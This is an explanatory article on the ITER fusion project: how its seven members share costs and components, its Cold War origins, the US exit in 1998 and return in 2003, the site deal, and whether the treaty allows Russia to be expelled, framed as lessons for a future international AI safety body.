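# ITER: how a fusion project has kept rival powers as members, and what an AI safety body could take from it

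## What is ITER and who belongs to it?

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Its purpose is to test whether fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, could run power stations. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together under a treaty, the ITER Agreement, which they signed in Paris on 21 November 2006. The name was originally short for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, though the project now prefers to explain it as Latin for "the way".

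Very few projects of this size have the United States, China and Russia as paying partners at the same time, and no party has left since the ITER treaty came into force in 2007. That record matters to people who want rival governments to set up a joint AI safety body, which would need to keep some of the same governments as members.

### One machine that does not come apart

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER will use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, whose nuclei fuse to produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 150 million degrees Celsius before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from its atoms. A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold such a plasma away from the walls of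 a doughnut-shaped steel chamber.

Physicists measure a tokamak's performance by Q, the ratio of the power its fusion reactions produce to the heating power supplied from outside. Other things being equal, a larger tokamak reaches a higher Q, according to ITER's *FAQs*. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy. The helium nucleus is electrically charged, so the magnetic field holds it in and it heats the plasma. At a Q of 5, the helium therefore supplies as much heat as the outside heaters do, and at a Q of 10 it supplies two thirds of the total. A plasma that supplies more than half of its own heat is called a "burning plasma", and ITER's main scientific purpose is to make and study one.

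The best earlier result from a magnetic machine came from JET, a European tokamak in England, which in 1997 produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 0.67. ITER's target is 500 megawatts from 50, for 400 to 600 seconds. Its plasma will fill 830 cubic metres, about six times the volume in JT-60SA, the European-Japanese machine that is now the largest in operation. If the seven Members had each built a machine of JET's size, each would have reached a Q of about 0.67. They needed one much larger machine, and according to the *FAQs*, no Member had the money and the skills to build it alone.

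The reactor's assembly also ties the partners together. Its plasma chamber, the vacuum vessel, has nine wedge-shaped steel sectors, each more than 14 metres high and 440 tonnes in weight, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Before a sector goes into the reactor pit, crews join it to two of the large magnet coils and to thermal shields to form a "sector module". ITER's *Sector module insertion* describes one module with a vessel sector and thermal panels from South Korea and a pair of coils from Europe and Japan. Once all nine modules are in the pit, crews will weld the sectors into a single chamber 19.4 metres across, which also serves as the first safety barrier around the fuel. The chamber cannot hold plasma with a sector missing. If a partner left, the others could not run the machine without its pieces, and it could not usefully take them home.

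ITER will generate no electricity. Its 500 megawatts of output are heat, and the tenfold gain counts only the power that goes into the plasma. The plant needs much more, perhaps another 300 megawatts of electricity during operation, according to World Nuclear News. A steam plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so even with turbines ITER would produce only a little over half of those 300 megawatts. The ITER Organization concedes that the design is inefficient as a power plant, because it includes backup systems and far more measuring instruments than a power station would need. The partners will learn how a burning plasma behaves, whether the technologies of a fusion plant work together, and whether a reactor can make its own tritium from lithium, since the world's tritium supply is too small for future power stations.

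### Seven Members, thirty-four countries

The ITER Agreement has seven parties, called Members. The EU takes part through Euratom, its atomic energy community. Euratom is also the Host Party because the reactor is on its territory, and France is the Host State. Euratom pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six Members pay 9.1 percent each, according to ITER's published figures, which add up to slightly more than 100 percent. The Members will share costs more equally once the reactor is running.

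| Member | Share of construction | Share of operation | Agency that delivers the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (Euratom) | 45.6% | 34% | Fusion for Energy |
| China | 9.1% | 10% | ITER China |
| India | 9.1% | 10% | ITER-India |
| Japan | 9.1% | 13% | National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 10% | ITER Korea |
| Russia | 9.1% | 10% | Project Center ITER, part of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom |
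| United States | 9.1% | 13% | US ITER, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |

Every Member has a right to all of the scientific results, whatever its share of the cost. On paper, this is a good bargain for the six smaller contributors, each of which pays between 9 and 13 percent, depending on the country and the phase.

Counts of the countries involved range from 33 to 35. Nuclear Engineering International gives 33, which is the 27 EU states plus the six other Members. Adding Switzerland, which joined Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, on 1 January 2026, makes 34. World Nuclear News gives 35, which fits the years when Britain also took part.

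Britain no longer belongs to ITER. It was a member through Euratom, which it left along with the EU, and at first it meant to stay in the project. In September 2023 its government announced that it would not seek an association with Euratom and would follow a national fusion strategy. ITER still honours its existing contracts with British companies but signs no new ones, and it generally no longer hires British citizens. Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada each have a technical cooperation agreement with ITER but are not Members.

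### Who does what

The ITER Agreement created an international body, the ITER Organization, with its seat at the reactor site. According to ITER's annual report, Article 3 gives it the task of building, operating, using and shutting down the reactor, and of helping the Members' laboratories to use it. The ITER Organization is responsible for the overall design and assembles the machine. Since 2012 it has also held a licence as a nuclear operator under French law. It therefore answers to the French safety regulator, the ASNR, as well as to its Members, including China, Russia and the United States. The regulator's rulings directly affect the project's cost and schedule. The ASNR recently agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from the French rules on pressure equipment, which ITER (2026) expects to save money and time.

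The Members, rather than the ITER Organization, buy most of the machine. Each does so through a Domestic Agency, a legal entity with its own staff and budget that places contracts with industry. The Members provide about nine tenths of what they owe as in-kind contributions, meaning finished components, systems or buildings delivered to the site in France. For each set of components, the ITER Organization and a Domestic Agency sign a contract called a procurement arrangement. The public money goes largely to companies that the Domestic Agencies choose.

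Fusion for Energy, the European agency for ITER, has spent more than 7 billion euros on ITER and related projects since 2007, through more than 1,400 contracts with at least 2,700 companies. Its largest recent delivery was the fifth and last European sector of the vacuum vessel, which reached the site in the autumn of 2026, sixteen years after manufacturing began (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). South Korea made the other four sectors. It had originally agreed to make two, and in 2016 it took over two that Europe was due to build.

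The *FAQs* say that sharing out the manufacture made ITER considerably more complex, but that the Members chose this arrangement from the start because each wanted its own industry and engineers to be ready for the next step, a demonstration power plant. A Member's contribution is therefore also an investment in its own firms, which gives it a reason to stay that has little to do with goodwill towards the other six.

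The ITER Council sits above both the ITER Organization and the agencies. All seven Members have seats on it and decide under the voting rules in the ITER Agreement. It typically meets in June and November to review progress, schedule, budget and risks, according to ITER's *Governance week* (2026). One advisory committee reports to it on management and another on science and technology. ITER's *All efforts converging toward the start of machine assembly* (2019) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, sends a representative to the Council because the agency's head is the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps the text on behalf of the parties. Eisuke Tada of Japan chairs the Council in 2026. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, runs the ITER Organization and reports to the Council.

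### Where construction stands

The project now works to a plan with the name Baseline 2024, which the ITER Organization and the seven Domestic Agencies drew up after the previous schedule had become untenable. The Council endorsed its overall approach in November 2024, as ITER's *Support for baseline approach* (2024) records. Its main dates are these:

- 2034: research operation starts, with plasmas of ordinary hydrogen and of deuterium
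- 2036: the magnets reach full energy
- 2039: operation with deuterium and tritium starts

The most important experiments, which use tritium, can begin in 2039. The plan splits them into two phases, the first with a limited amount of fusion. Engineers will then upgrade the machine, and the project aims to meet all of its goals, including the tenfold gain, only in the second phase.

The European Commission's new fusion strategy keeps to the first of these dates, with the initial phase of assembly complete in 2033, according to UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034*. It also aims to create the conditions for building the first commercial plants by 2034, the year ITER is due to start research. The Commission's target may be optimistic, but if it is met, ITER's results will come late for the first generation of plants.

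Assembly has gone well recently, after a poor start. Crews lowered a sector module into the pit in May 2022 but had to lift it out 14 months later for repairs. They began again in April 2025, and by 28 July 2026 six of the nine modules were in place, almost six months ahead of schedule according to ITER (2026). Crews installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November. It was the first that had to go down between two modules already in place. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that the load weighed some 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear and had less than five centimetres of room on either side at the tightest points. The descent took four hours. The ITER Organization expects to install the last two modules by early spring 2027, while the trade agency NucNet expects this by the second quarter. Crews will then align and weld the ring.

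Estimates of how complete the reactor is vary with the source and with what is measured. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, said in November 2026 that the reactor complex was 85 percent complete, according to Ведомости's *Лихачев* (2026). He speaks for a supplier, and the figure evidently refers to construction, with years of installation and testing still ahead. ITER (2025) gives a more exact measure, two indices that compare the work done with the work planned and with the money spent. Both were above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, which means the project was slightly early and slightly under budget. These are good results, but they are measured against a plan that was then barely a year old. The original plan scheduled the first plasma for 2018, and its successor scheduled it for 2025.

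### The Russian exception

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and laboratories broke off most of their research ties with Russia but kept working with it on ITER. On 25 and 26 June 2026, Russian representatives sat in the Council with those of the EU and the United States, and all seven Members pledged their continued support, according to ITER (2026). In November a Rosatom institute announced a contract with the ITER Organization to commission Russian equipment on the French site until 2031, according to RusCable's *АО «НИИЭФА» заключило соглашение с международной организацией ИТЭР о начале работ* (2026). Likhachev says that Russia never considered leaving. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, announced on 2 December that Russians would take a number of posts in the project's management.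 This claim rests on his statement alone, and he does not name the posts in the account in ПРАЙМ's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026).

The EU is uneasy about this. Fusion has become a strategic priority for it, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes a dilemma in Brussels over its continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology. It is also odd that a Russian state company can get new ITER contracts while a British company cannot, even though Britain supports Ukraine and has fusion expertise of its own.

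The welded ring partly explains this, since nobody can cut one partner's parts out of a half-built reactor. But it isn't the whole explanation, because work can move from one country's factories to another's, as it did when Europe handed two vessel sectors to South Korea in 2016. After February 2022 the Western Members had strong reasons to look for a way to do without Russia, yet Russia is still a Member.

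## How did Cold War rivals come to design one reactor, and who left and returned?

Between the 1985 summit that started the project and the 2006 treaty, ITER consisted of drawings, test pieces and design teams, and any partner could leave without breaking a promise to build. The United States left in 1998 and returned in 2003, while the Soviet Union, and then Russia, stayed throughout. These years are a rough test of what keeps partners together without a binding treaty or a half-built machine.

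### Talking through the Cold War

Soviet and Western fusion scientists were in contact long before ITER. *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of ITER's engineering handbook, dates the start of cooperation to a Soviet visit in 1956 to Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre. Two years later, at a conference in Geneva, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich called for worldwide collaboration on fusion, and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, supported him. In June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on atomic energy research, with fusion as one of its three fields.

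Exchanges under this agreement stopped for nearly two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, then resumed on a narrower list of topics. In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, the United States decided to let three other science agreements with the Soviet Union lapse but kept the one on atomic energy.

When that agreement came up for renewal in 1983, American officials argued about it in secret memos, now in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file. The intelligence agencies feared that Soviet visitors would learn from American equipment and wanted to limit the exchanges to theory and data analysis. John Lenczowski of the National Security Council complained that the country had no effective way to keep KGB agents out. The Energy Department wanted to continue because it thought the United States gained more from the exchanges than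 the Soviets did. Soviet scientists could read almost all of the department's fusion research in the open literature, while the Americans got nearly all of their detailed knowledge of the Soviet programme through the exchanges. The Soviets had also invented the tokamak, on which the department was spending most of its fusion money. The exchanges cost very little, since each side paid for its own travellers, and the State Department liked being able to tighten or relax them as relations changed.

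This cheap, flexible arrangement was easy to keep, but it could not produce a reactor. The same was true of INTOR, the International Tokamak Reactor, a joint study that grew out of the Nixon-Brezhnev summit. From the late 1970s, experts from Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna two to four times a year, for a week or two at a time, and worked on shared problems in between. They learned to use the same assumptions and made friendships that later helped ITER. But INTOR had no single management and no clear goal. Participants remember that "things started cycling", according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025).

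By 1983 each of the four was setting up a team to design its own next machine, and the designs differed widely. The major radius, the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma, was 3 metres in the American design and 6.3 metres in the Soviet one. Spears and colleagues suggest that the Americans kept theirs small because they expected a limited budget. They had reason to, because although Congress had backed a doubling of fusion spending in 1980, the next administration did not support it, and a well-advanced American reactor design went no further.

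### What each side wanted in Geneva

Evgeny Velikhov had headed the Soviet fusion programme since 1973 and had known Mikhail Gorbachev since their student days. In an interview with Petrov (2015), in *Evgeny Velikhov*, he says Western governments had been discussing fusion cooperation without the Soviet Union since their 1982 Versailles summit, but the talks had stalled. When Gorbachev became General Secretary in 1985 and prepared to visit Paris, Velikhov suggested a joint reactor to him. President Mitterrand took up the idea at once, and it went onto the agenda for Gorbachev's first meeting with Ronald Reagan, in Geneva that November.

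Gorbachev wanted to reduce the tension and cost of the Cold War. According to Velikhov, fusion suited him because it was one of the fields where the Soviet Union could work on equal terms with any country. Velikhov also wanted to help his own programme, as he admitted in a 2005 interview quoted in ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*.

The Americans were divided. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his deputy Richard Perle opposed the plan, and Perle asked Velikhov why the United States needed Soviet fusion. Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, remembered shouting matches in the White House Situation Room with officials who thought the plan would give away the secret of "Star Wars", Reagan's proposed missile defence. The Energy Department and much of the State Department supported it. Reagan's motive is known only at second hand. Michael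 Roberts, who led the American fusion delegation in 1985, told Degitz (*Michael Roberts*, 2015) that he had heard the president liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together for a time.

The White House's *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), a fact sheet for the press in Geneva, gives the official reasons why fusion was safe to share. Scientists in many countries already understood the basics, and several nations, including the Soviet Union, had built and run advanced machines. Fusion might supply energy in the middle or late twenty-first century, after researchers had solved many problems, so the partners were not yet competing for a market. The plan also covered only magnetic fusion, which helped because the main alternative, inertial confinement, is closer to weapons physics. Inertial confinement crushes small pellets of fuel, and the Energy Department described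 it in 1983 as mostly classified.

Fusion had some military implications, although ITER's own history says it had none. The intelligence agencies had worried about equipment and measuring instruments, and the Energy Department valued the exchanges partly for what they revealed about Soviet technologies with possible military uses. The White House promised that Western participants would follow the rules of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to communist countries. Governments could restrict the sensitive parts of fusion and share the rest.

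Reagan and Gorbachev put fusion last among the 13 points of their joint statement. They called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion but did not commit to any funding, design or date. At their next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, they brought in Euratom and Japan, and the four parties agreed on the name ITER in Vienna in March 1987.

### Four partners and three design sites

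The partners then worked in short stages under the auspices of the IAEA, and no stage committed anyone to the next one or to building the reactor.

| Phase | Years | Partners | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design | 1988–1990 | Euratom, Japan, Soviet Union, United States | A joint outline design and a first cost estimate |
| Engineering design | 1992–1998 | Euratom, Japan, Russia, United States | A complete design, with roughly equal shares of the work |
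| Extension | 1998–2001 | Euratom, Japan, Russia | A new design at about half the cost |
| Treaty talks | 2001–2006 | Euratom, Japan and Russia, with others joining and leaving | To negotiate a treaty and keep the design team together |

For the conceptual design, 40 to 50 engineers from the four parties came to Garching, near Munich, for several months at a time. The British government stressed to Parliament that the work was "limited to conceptual design" (Hansard, 1988). Each party continued to design its own reactor at home. The joint team estimated that ITER would cost about 6 billion dollars to build and 13.1 billion over its lifetime, in 1989 prices. The partners kept the figures confidential at first so that officials, above all in Washington, could be properly briefed.

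The engineering phase was meant to give governments everything they needed to decide on construction, including specifications ready for tender. The four insisted that each of them should be able to build the reactor alone if the others dropped out, so they needed an early agreement on intellectual property.

The four parties could not agree on where to put the design team. The United States offered San Diego, Europe offered Garching and Japan offered Naka, and the design phase missed its planned start in January 1991. Romano Toschi, who led the European side, proposed using all three sites, and the others had accepted by July. The Soviet Union then broke up, Russia took its place, and the four signed the agreement in July 1992.

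The three sites were about eight time zones apart, and the staff copied drawings between them once a day. San Diego was in charge of planning and procedures, while Garching and Naka did more of the hardware work. Russia had no site, but a design office at the Efremov Institute in St Petersburg worked daily with all three and drew money from a joint fund. This gave Russian engineers regular project work during the hardest years of the country's transition.

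The central team had almost no money of its own for design or research. Each party kept its funds at home and spent them through a "home team", which earned credit for the tasks it carried out for the central team. The first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, asked the parties for control of about 20 percent of their research budgets. They refused, and he resigned in 1994. His successor, Robert Aymar, let the home teams share in the design and concentrated the research on seven large test projects.

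One of these projects tested a model of the central solenoid, the magnet in the hole of the doughnut. All four parties made superconducting wire for it, Europe and Russia encased the cable in metal from the United States, and Japan built the coil and the test facility. No party could start until all had agreed on who did what, so the slowest partner delayed everyone. Once under way, the projects went well, partly because national pride was at stake.

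By 1998 the four had shown that they could build hardware together, but none of them had a firm plan to host the reactor. In 1996 Japan had unofficially indicated that it might pay 70 percent of the cost as host, with the others paying 10 percent each. Then Japanese environmentalists began to object to the tritium, and the government became less interested. Italy had a moratorium on nuclear plants, and Britain said little more about its plans.

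### Why the United States left

The team delivered its final design in January 1998. The reactor had a major radius of 8.1 metres and about three times the fusion power of the one now under construction. It would cost 7.2 billion dollars to build, plus 1.2 billion for management and research during construction. The direct cost had risen by 85 percent since the conceptual design, while American prices had risen by 30 percent.

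In its report for the 1998 budget, the House Appropriations Committee had already provided 55.4 million dollars as the "final contribution" to ITER's engineering design and said the United States had no further obligation. By October 1997, cuts in the fusion budget had led the Energy Department's fusion advisers to steer the US programme towards basic science, with only a small role in ITER.

Some American physicists also said openly that ITER would not reach its goal of ignition, the state in which a plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating. Spears and colleagues reply that most plasma physicists thought ignition very likely in a machine of that size, but accept that nobody could prove it. Oil was cheap at the time, so few people in Washington felt an urgent need for a new source of energy. Spears and colleagues also suspect that the United States saw the lack of a site as a sign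 that Europe and Japan were not serious.

The Energy Department wanted to stay in ITER. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), two advisory committees had encouraged the department to continue with ITER or with something cheaper. At American request, the ITER Council agreed in February 1998 to study cheaper, less ambitious designs. The House Appropriations Committee still complained that ITER's supporters had addressed only one of its concerns. It also questioned whether the tokamak was the most promising technology, an objection that a cheaper tokamak could not answer.

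The agreement expired on 21 July 1998. Europe, Japan and Russia had signed a three-year extension, and the US Energy Department had been ready to sign for months but gave way to Congress, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Extension Agreement* (1998). The extension would have committed the United States to 12 million dollars in the first year (Nuclear Engineering International), about 5 percent of a fusion budget that AIP put at 229 million dollars. In September the new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed a one-year extension on his own (AIP, 1998). At a Council meeting in Yokohama in October, however, the American side told its partners that it had no appropriations and had suspended its participation, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Plans to Move Forward* (1998).

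The American objections concerned cost, physics and the value of fusion itself, and rivalry with Moscow played no visible part in them. The United States left although it was the richest of the four partners, while Russia stayed through an economic collapse. Velikhov's strong support in Moscow and the joint fund helped keep Russia in. In Washington the project's supporters were officials and scientists, and the committees that controlled the money had no comparable reason to continue.

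### What the exit cost

The other three carried on and kept spending at the planned level. Their legal position was weak because the agreement had been among four parties. By January 2000 they could no longer call their meetings a Council.

They also changed the goal from ignition to a Q of at least 10, at about half the direct cost. The three then spent most of 1999 arguing over how to do this. Japan wanted to settle on a design quickly so that it could bid to host, while Europe wanted deeper cuts in case it had to build alone. In October Aymar stopped waiting and chose a machine with a major radius of 6.2 metres and 500 megawatts of fusion power, essentially today's ITER. The final report followed in July 2001. A later estimate put the direct cost at 2.8 billion dollars in 1989 prices, just under half that of the 1998 design.

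It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the American exit. According to Fusion Power Associates, ITER's technical advisers thought in January 1998 that the design was ready for a decision to build that summer. But no government had firmly offered a site, so construction would probably not have followed even if the United States had signed. Spears and colleagues blame the partners' ambition more than the exit. They argue that pursuing ignition set fusion back by more than a decade, and that the 1999 design was close to what Europe already had in 1988. The project did lose its San Diego site and its American designers because of the exit, and some of those designers did not know until the last minute whether they would keep their places on the team.

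The United States lost less by leaving than one might expect. It finished the research tasks it had promised, and from 2001 its physicists could share data with ITER's through a separate group under the IAEA. It had no part in choosing the new design, but that design was the cheaper machine it had asked for, and the others had paid to develop it. Its largest direct loss was probably the national fusion project it worked on in the meantime, which it was preparing to cancel about six years later, according to CORDIS's *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER*.

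In November 2002 a team of American cost experts under Dan Lehman of the Energy Department spent several days in Garching reviewing the new cost estimate. They found it credible and called the design "unusually mature" for a project at that stage. At the end of January 2003 the United States announced that it would return. It took the same 10 percent share of construction as the newcomers and later got the same single vote in the Council for that phase.

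The United States' return was good for the project, but it showed future doubters in Congress that the country could leave with few consequences and rejoin later. The withdrawal rules in the 2006 treaty make leaving harder.

### New partners

The United States returned as other countries were joining. Treaty talks had begun in November 2001 among Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia. China expressed interest in the second half of 2002 and joined the talks in February 2003, at the same time as the United States. South Korea followed in June, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). The talks could not start without at least one offer of a site, and Canada had made the first, near Toronto. But Canada planned to recover the cost of the buildings by leasing them to the project, which made its offer more expensive for the others, and it withdrew in December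 2003. India joined last, in December 2005.

The newcomers had done none of the work on the engineering design, yet they came in as full parties. For their tenth of the cost, they would get a right to the results and a finished design on which other countries had spent about 660 million euros in research since 1992. But each new party made a decision harder to reach. When Aymar left in 2003 to run CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, he apologised for not having brought the decision to build any closer. The number of participants was one reason for the delay.

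### Cadarache or Rokkasho

The reactor's host would pay much more and would get most of the local jobs and construction contracts. In June 2002 Europe offered Cadarache in southern France and Vandellòs in Spain, and Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. A joint team inspected these sites and the Canadian one and reported in January 2003 that all four were suitable. Spears and colleagues point out that nobody would have proposed an unsuitable site. Since the inspection had ruled out none of the sites, politicians had to choose among them.

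Europe first had to choose between its own two candidate sites, which took until November 2003. France got the reactor, and Spain got the European procurement agency and the promise of a senior post in the project. Europe later made a similar, larger deal with Japan.

Ministers met in December 2003 expecting to announce a site, but the six parties were evenly split. China and Russia supported the European Union's candidate, Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Japan's, Rokkasho. Further technical questions to both sides did not break the tie, and by March 2004 the comparison of the sites was finished.

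The way out came from an idea that Rob Goldston, an American negotiator and head of the Princeton fusion laboratory, had raised at the December meeting. He suggested that the parties look at a broader programme of fusion projects instead of a single machine. There would then be a second prize for whoever lost the reactor. It still took another year and a half. On 28 June 2005, in Moscow, the ministers agreed on Cadarache, after Euratom and Japan had settled what the side without the reactor would receive:

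- Euratom and Japan would each put 46 billion yen, or 339 million euros, into joint fusion projects in Japan.
- Japanese suppliers would make part of what Euratom owed the project, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost.
- Japan would get more of the staff posts than its 10 percent contribution justified.
- Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for director-general.

Japanese industry could therefore expect roughly a fifth of the construction work, while Japan paid for a tenth. To get the site, Euratom paid half of the construction cost and also made these concessions.

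The settlement worked because the negotiators could divide the rest of the fusion programme, though not the reactor itself. They could trade posts, contracts and supporting laboratories, and the two candidates could agree on compensation between themselves without reopening the terms for everyone else. Japan might have left after losing the reactor, as the United States had left over a far smaller sum, but the bargain gave Japan more to gain by staying.

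When India joined six months later, the planned cost shares of half for Euratom and a tenth for each other party rose from 100 to 110 percent in total. The negotiators therefore divided the cost into eleven parts, with five for Euratom and one for each of the others, or about 45.5 and 9.1 percent. ITER publishes a slightly higher share for Euratom, 45.6 percent. The negotiators kept the extra tenth as a reserve, which the Council could call on only by a unanimous decision. On 1 April 2006 the seven parties adopted the final report on the negotiations, with the draft treaty ready to sign.

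## What does the ITER Agreement bind its members to, and can one be expelled?

The seven parties signed the ITER treaty in Paris in November 2006. It has 29 articles and two annexes, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). On the day they signed, the parties agreed to follow the treaty as far as their own laws permitted until all of them had ratified it. Any party could leave this interim arrangement on 120 days' notice. The treaty came into force on 24 October 2007, and no party could leave for the next ten years.

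Each Member must deliver its share of the reactor, license what it invents while doing so, and use the technology only for peaceful purposes. In return, it gets a seat on the ITER Council and a veto over the most important decisions.

### Which decisions need all seven Members

Article 6 gives the Council 26 powers. Twelve require unanimity, including most of those that could change the balance between the Members. On the rest, the Members must first try to reach consensus, and if they fail they take a weighted vote.

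| All seven must agree | A weighted vote is enough |
|---|---|
| Appointing or replacing the director-general | Appointing other senior staff |
| The total budget for each phase | The annual budget, within that total |
| Changes to how the Members share the cost | Annual accounts and reports |
| New Members, and agreements with outside countries | Rules for managing intellectual property |
| Recommending amendments to the treaty | Technical documents that supplement the design |
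| Loans, guarantees and waivers of immunity | Buying and selling land |

The voting weights "reflect" the Members' contributions, but the Agreement leaves the figures to the Council's Rules of Procedure, which also need unanimity. If the weights matched the construction shares and a bare majority were enough, Euratom would need one ally to win a vote, and the other six Members could outvote it only if they all agreed.

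Decisions that touch French safety or environmental law also need Euratom's agreement, and the Council can move work from one Member to another only with the consent of the Members concerned. Europe was able to transfer two vacuum vessel sectors to South Korea because both agreed. The other six Members cannot reassign Russia's components without Russia's consent.

Unanimity gives a Member that pays 9.1 percent the same power to block as one that pays 45.6 percent. Pietro Barabaschi became director-general in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Russia and the Western Members sanctioning it had to agree on him. After Britain decided to stay out of Euratom, its officials considered a cooperation agreement with ITER like Australia's. Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) pointed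 out that every Member, including Russia, would have had to approve this. Since 2020, British staff and companies had also needed the Council's approval to renew their contracts.

### Immunities

Under Article 12, each Member must grant the ITER Organization and its property the legal immunities "necessary for the exercise of its functions" on that Member's territory. The director-general, the staff, the Members' representatives on the Council and their experts get similar protection. They still have to obey French safety law. The competent authority must waive immunity if it would obstruct justice, but for the ITER Organization and its staff, the Council must first find unanimously that a waiver would not harm the project.

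European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) argues that these immunities make it harder to oversee sanctions. This is partly true, because France cannot simply cancel the protection of a Russian delegate who is there on Council business. But Article 12 does not cover the companies that supply the parts, so it gives Rosatom and its factories no immunity.

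### A term that ends too early

The Agreement's initial 35-year term ends in October 2042. Article 24 reserves the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, for de-activation, when the staff shut the reactor down and make it safe for France to dismantle. ITER plans twenty years of experiments, which leaves ten years of the term for construction.

Construction has taken much longer than ten years. Under Baseline 2024, operation with deuterium and tritium starts in 2039, after the date when de-activation should begin, October 2037.

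The Council can extend the term by up to ten years in total, again only by unanimity. It has to set up a special committee on the question by October 2034 and decide by October 2036, about three years before the most important experiments. Even with the full extension, the Agreement would end in 2052. Setting aside five years for de-activation would leave about 13 years of research from 2034, seven fewer than planned. Without de-activation there would be 18, which is still too few.

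The Members will therefore probably have to amend the treaty if they want the whole research programme. Under Article 28, an amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the Council and then ratification by all seven parties. A Member that had lost interest, or wanted a concession on something else, could then hold up the project.

### Can the others remove a Member?

Unlike some other treaties, the Agreement has no clause for expelling or suspending a Member. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can expel a state if the Security Council recommends it, and a state that falls two years behind with its dues normally loses its vote in the Assembly. The International Atomic Energy Agency can suspend a state that persistently violates its statute. ITER's negotiators must have known of these provisions, but they had recently seen the United States leave and come back, which may be why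 they wrote rules for withdrawal but not for expulsion.

European officials usually say that a member cannot be expelled. In March 2022 Jan Panek, a senior European Commission official responsible for ITER, told the European Parliament that no provision would allow a signatory to be excluded, as Science|Business reported. When members of the Parliament asked in 2025 how to end the dependence on Russia within ITER, the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state can leave only voluntarily, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

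Under the treaty's own procedures, a Member cannot be expelled without its consent. The Members could add an expulsion clause by amendment, but the Member they wanted to expel would have to ratify it. The Council also has a general power to do whatever is necessary for the project's purpose, but it can use that power only by unanimity, and the Agreement does not bar a Member from voting on its own case. The drafters did address conflicts of interest in mediation. If the Council's chair comes from a country that is party to a dispute, someone from another Member takes over as mediator.

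The general law of treaties offers another route, in which the member facing expulsion has no veto. Under Article 60 of its main text, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), if one party to a multilateral treaty commits a "material breach", the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty. They can do so among all the parties, or only between themselves and the party at fault. For a treaty that created an organisation, the second option would amount to expulsion.

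This rule may not apply to ITER, because the 1969 Vienna Convention covers treaties between states and Euratom is not a state. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) was meant to fill this gap but is still not in force. Neither India nor the United States has ratified the 1969 convention. However, international courts treat its rule on material breach as largely customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the convention. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that there is a right to end a treaty because of a breach even if the treaty does not mention one. A Member facing removal could still reply that the Vienna Convention gives way to an organisation's own rules, and that under ITER's rules Members leave only by giving notice.

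The six others would also need a material breach, which the Vienna Convention defines as a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". ITER's purpose is cooperation to show that fusion energy is feasible for peaceful uses. Russia's invasion of Ukraine violates the UN Charter, but it does not by itself violate the ITER Agreement. Article 20 requires peaceful use of the material, equipment and technology that the Members generate or receive through ITER, but it does not require the Members to be at peace.

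The other Members would have a strong case for material breach if Russia refused outright to deliver a component the reactor cannot run without, or used ITER technology in weapons. Late delivery would be a weaker ground, because the Members have tolerated so much of it, from Europe as well as from others.

The Vienna Convention sometimes lets a party withdraw from a treaty or end it because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but this doctrine gives no right to expel another party. The test is also strict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to get out of a treaty on building dams on the Danube, partly because the political changes since its signature were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has likewise changed Europe's politics far more than it has changed what anyone has to build for ITER.

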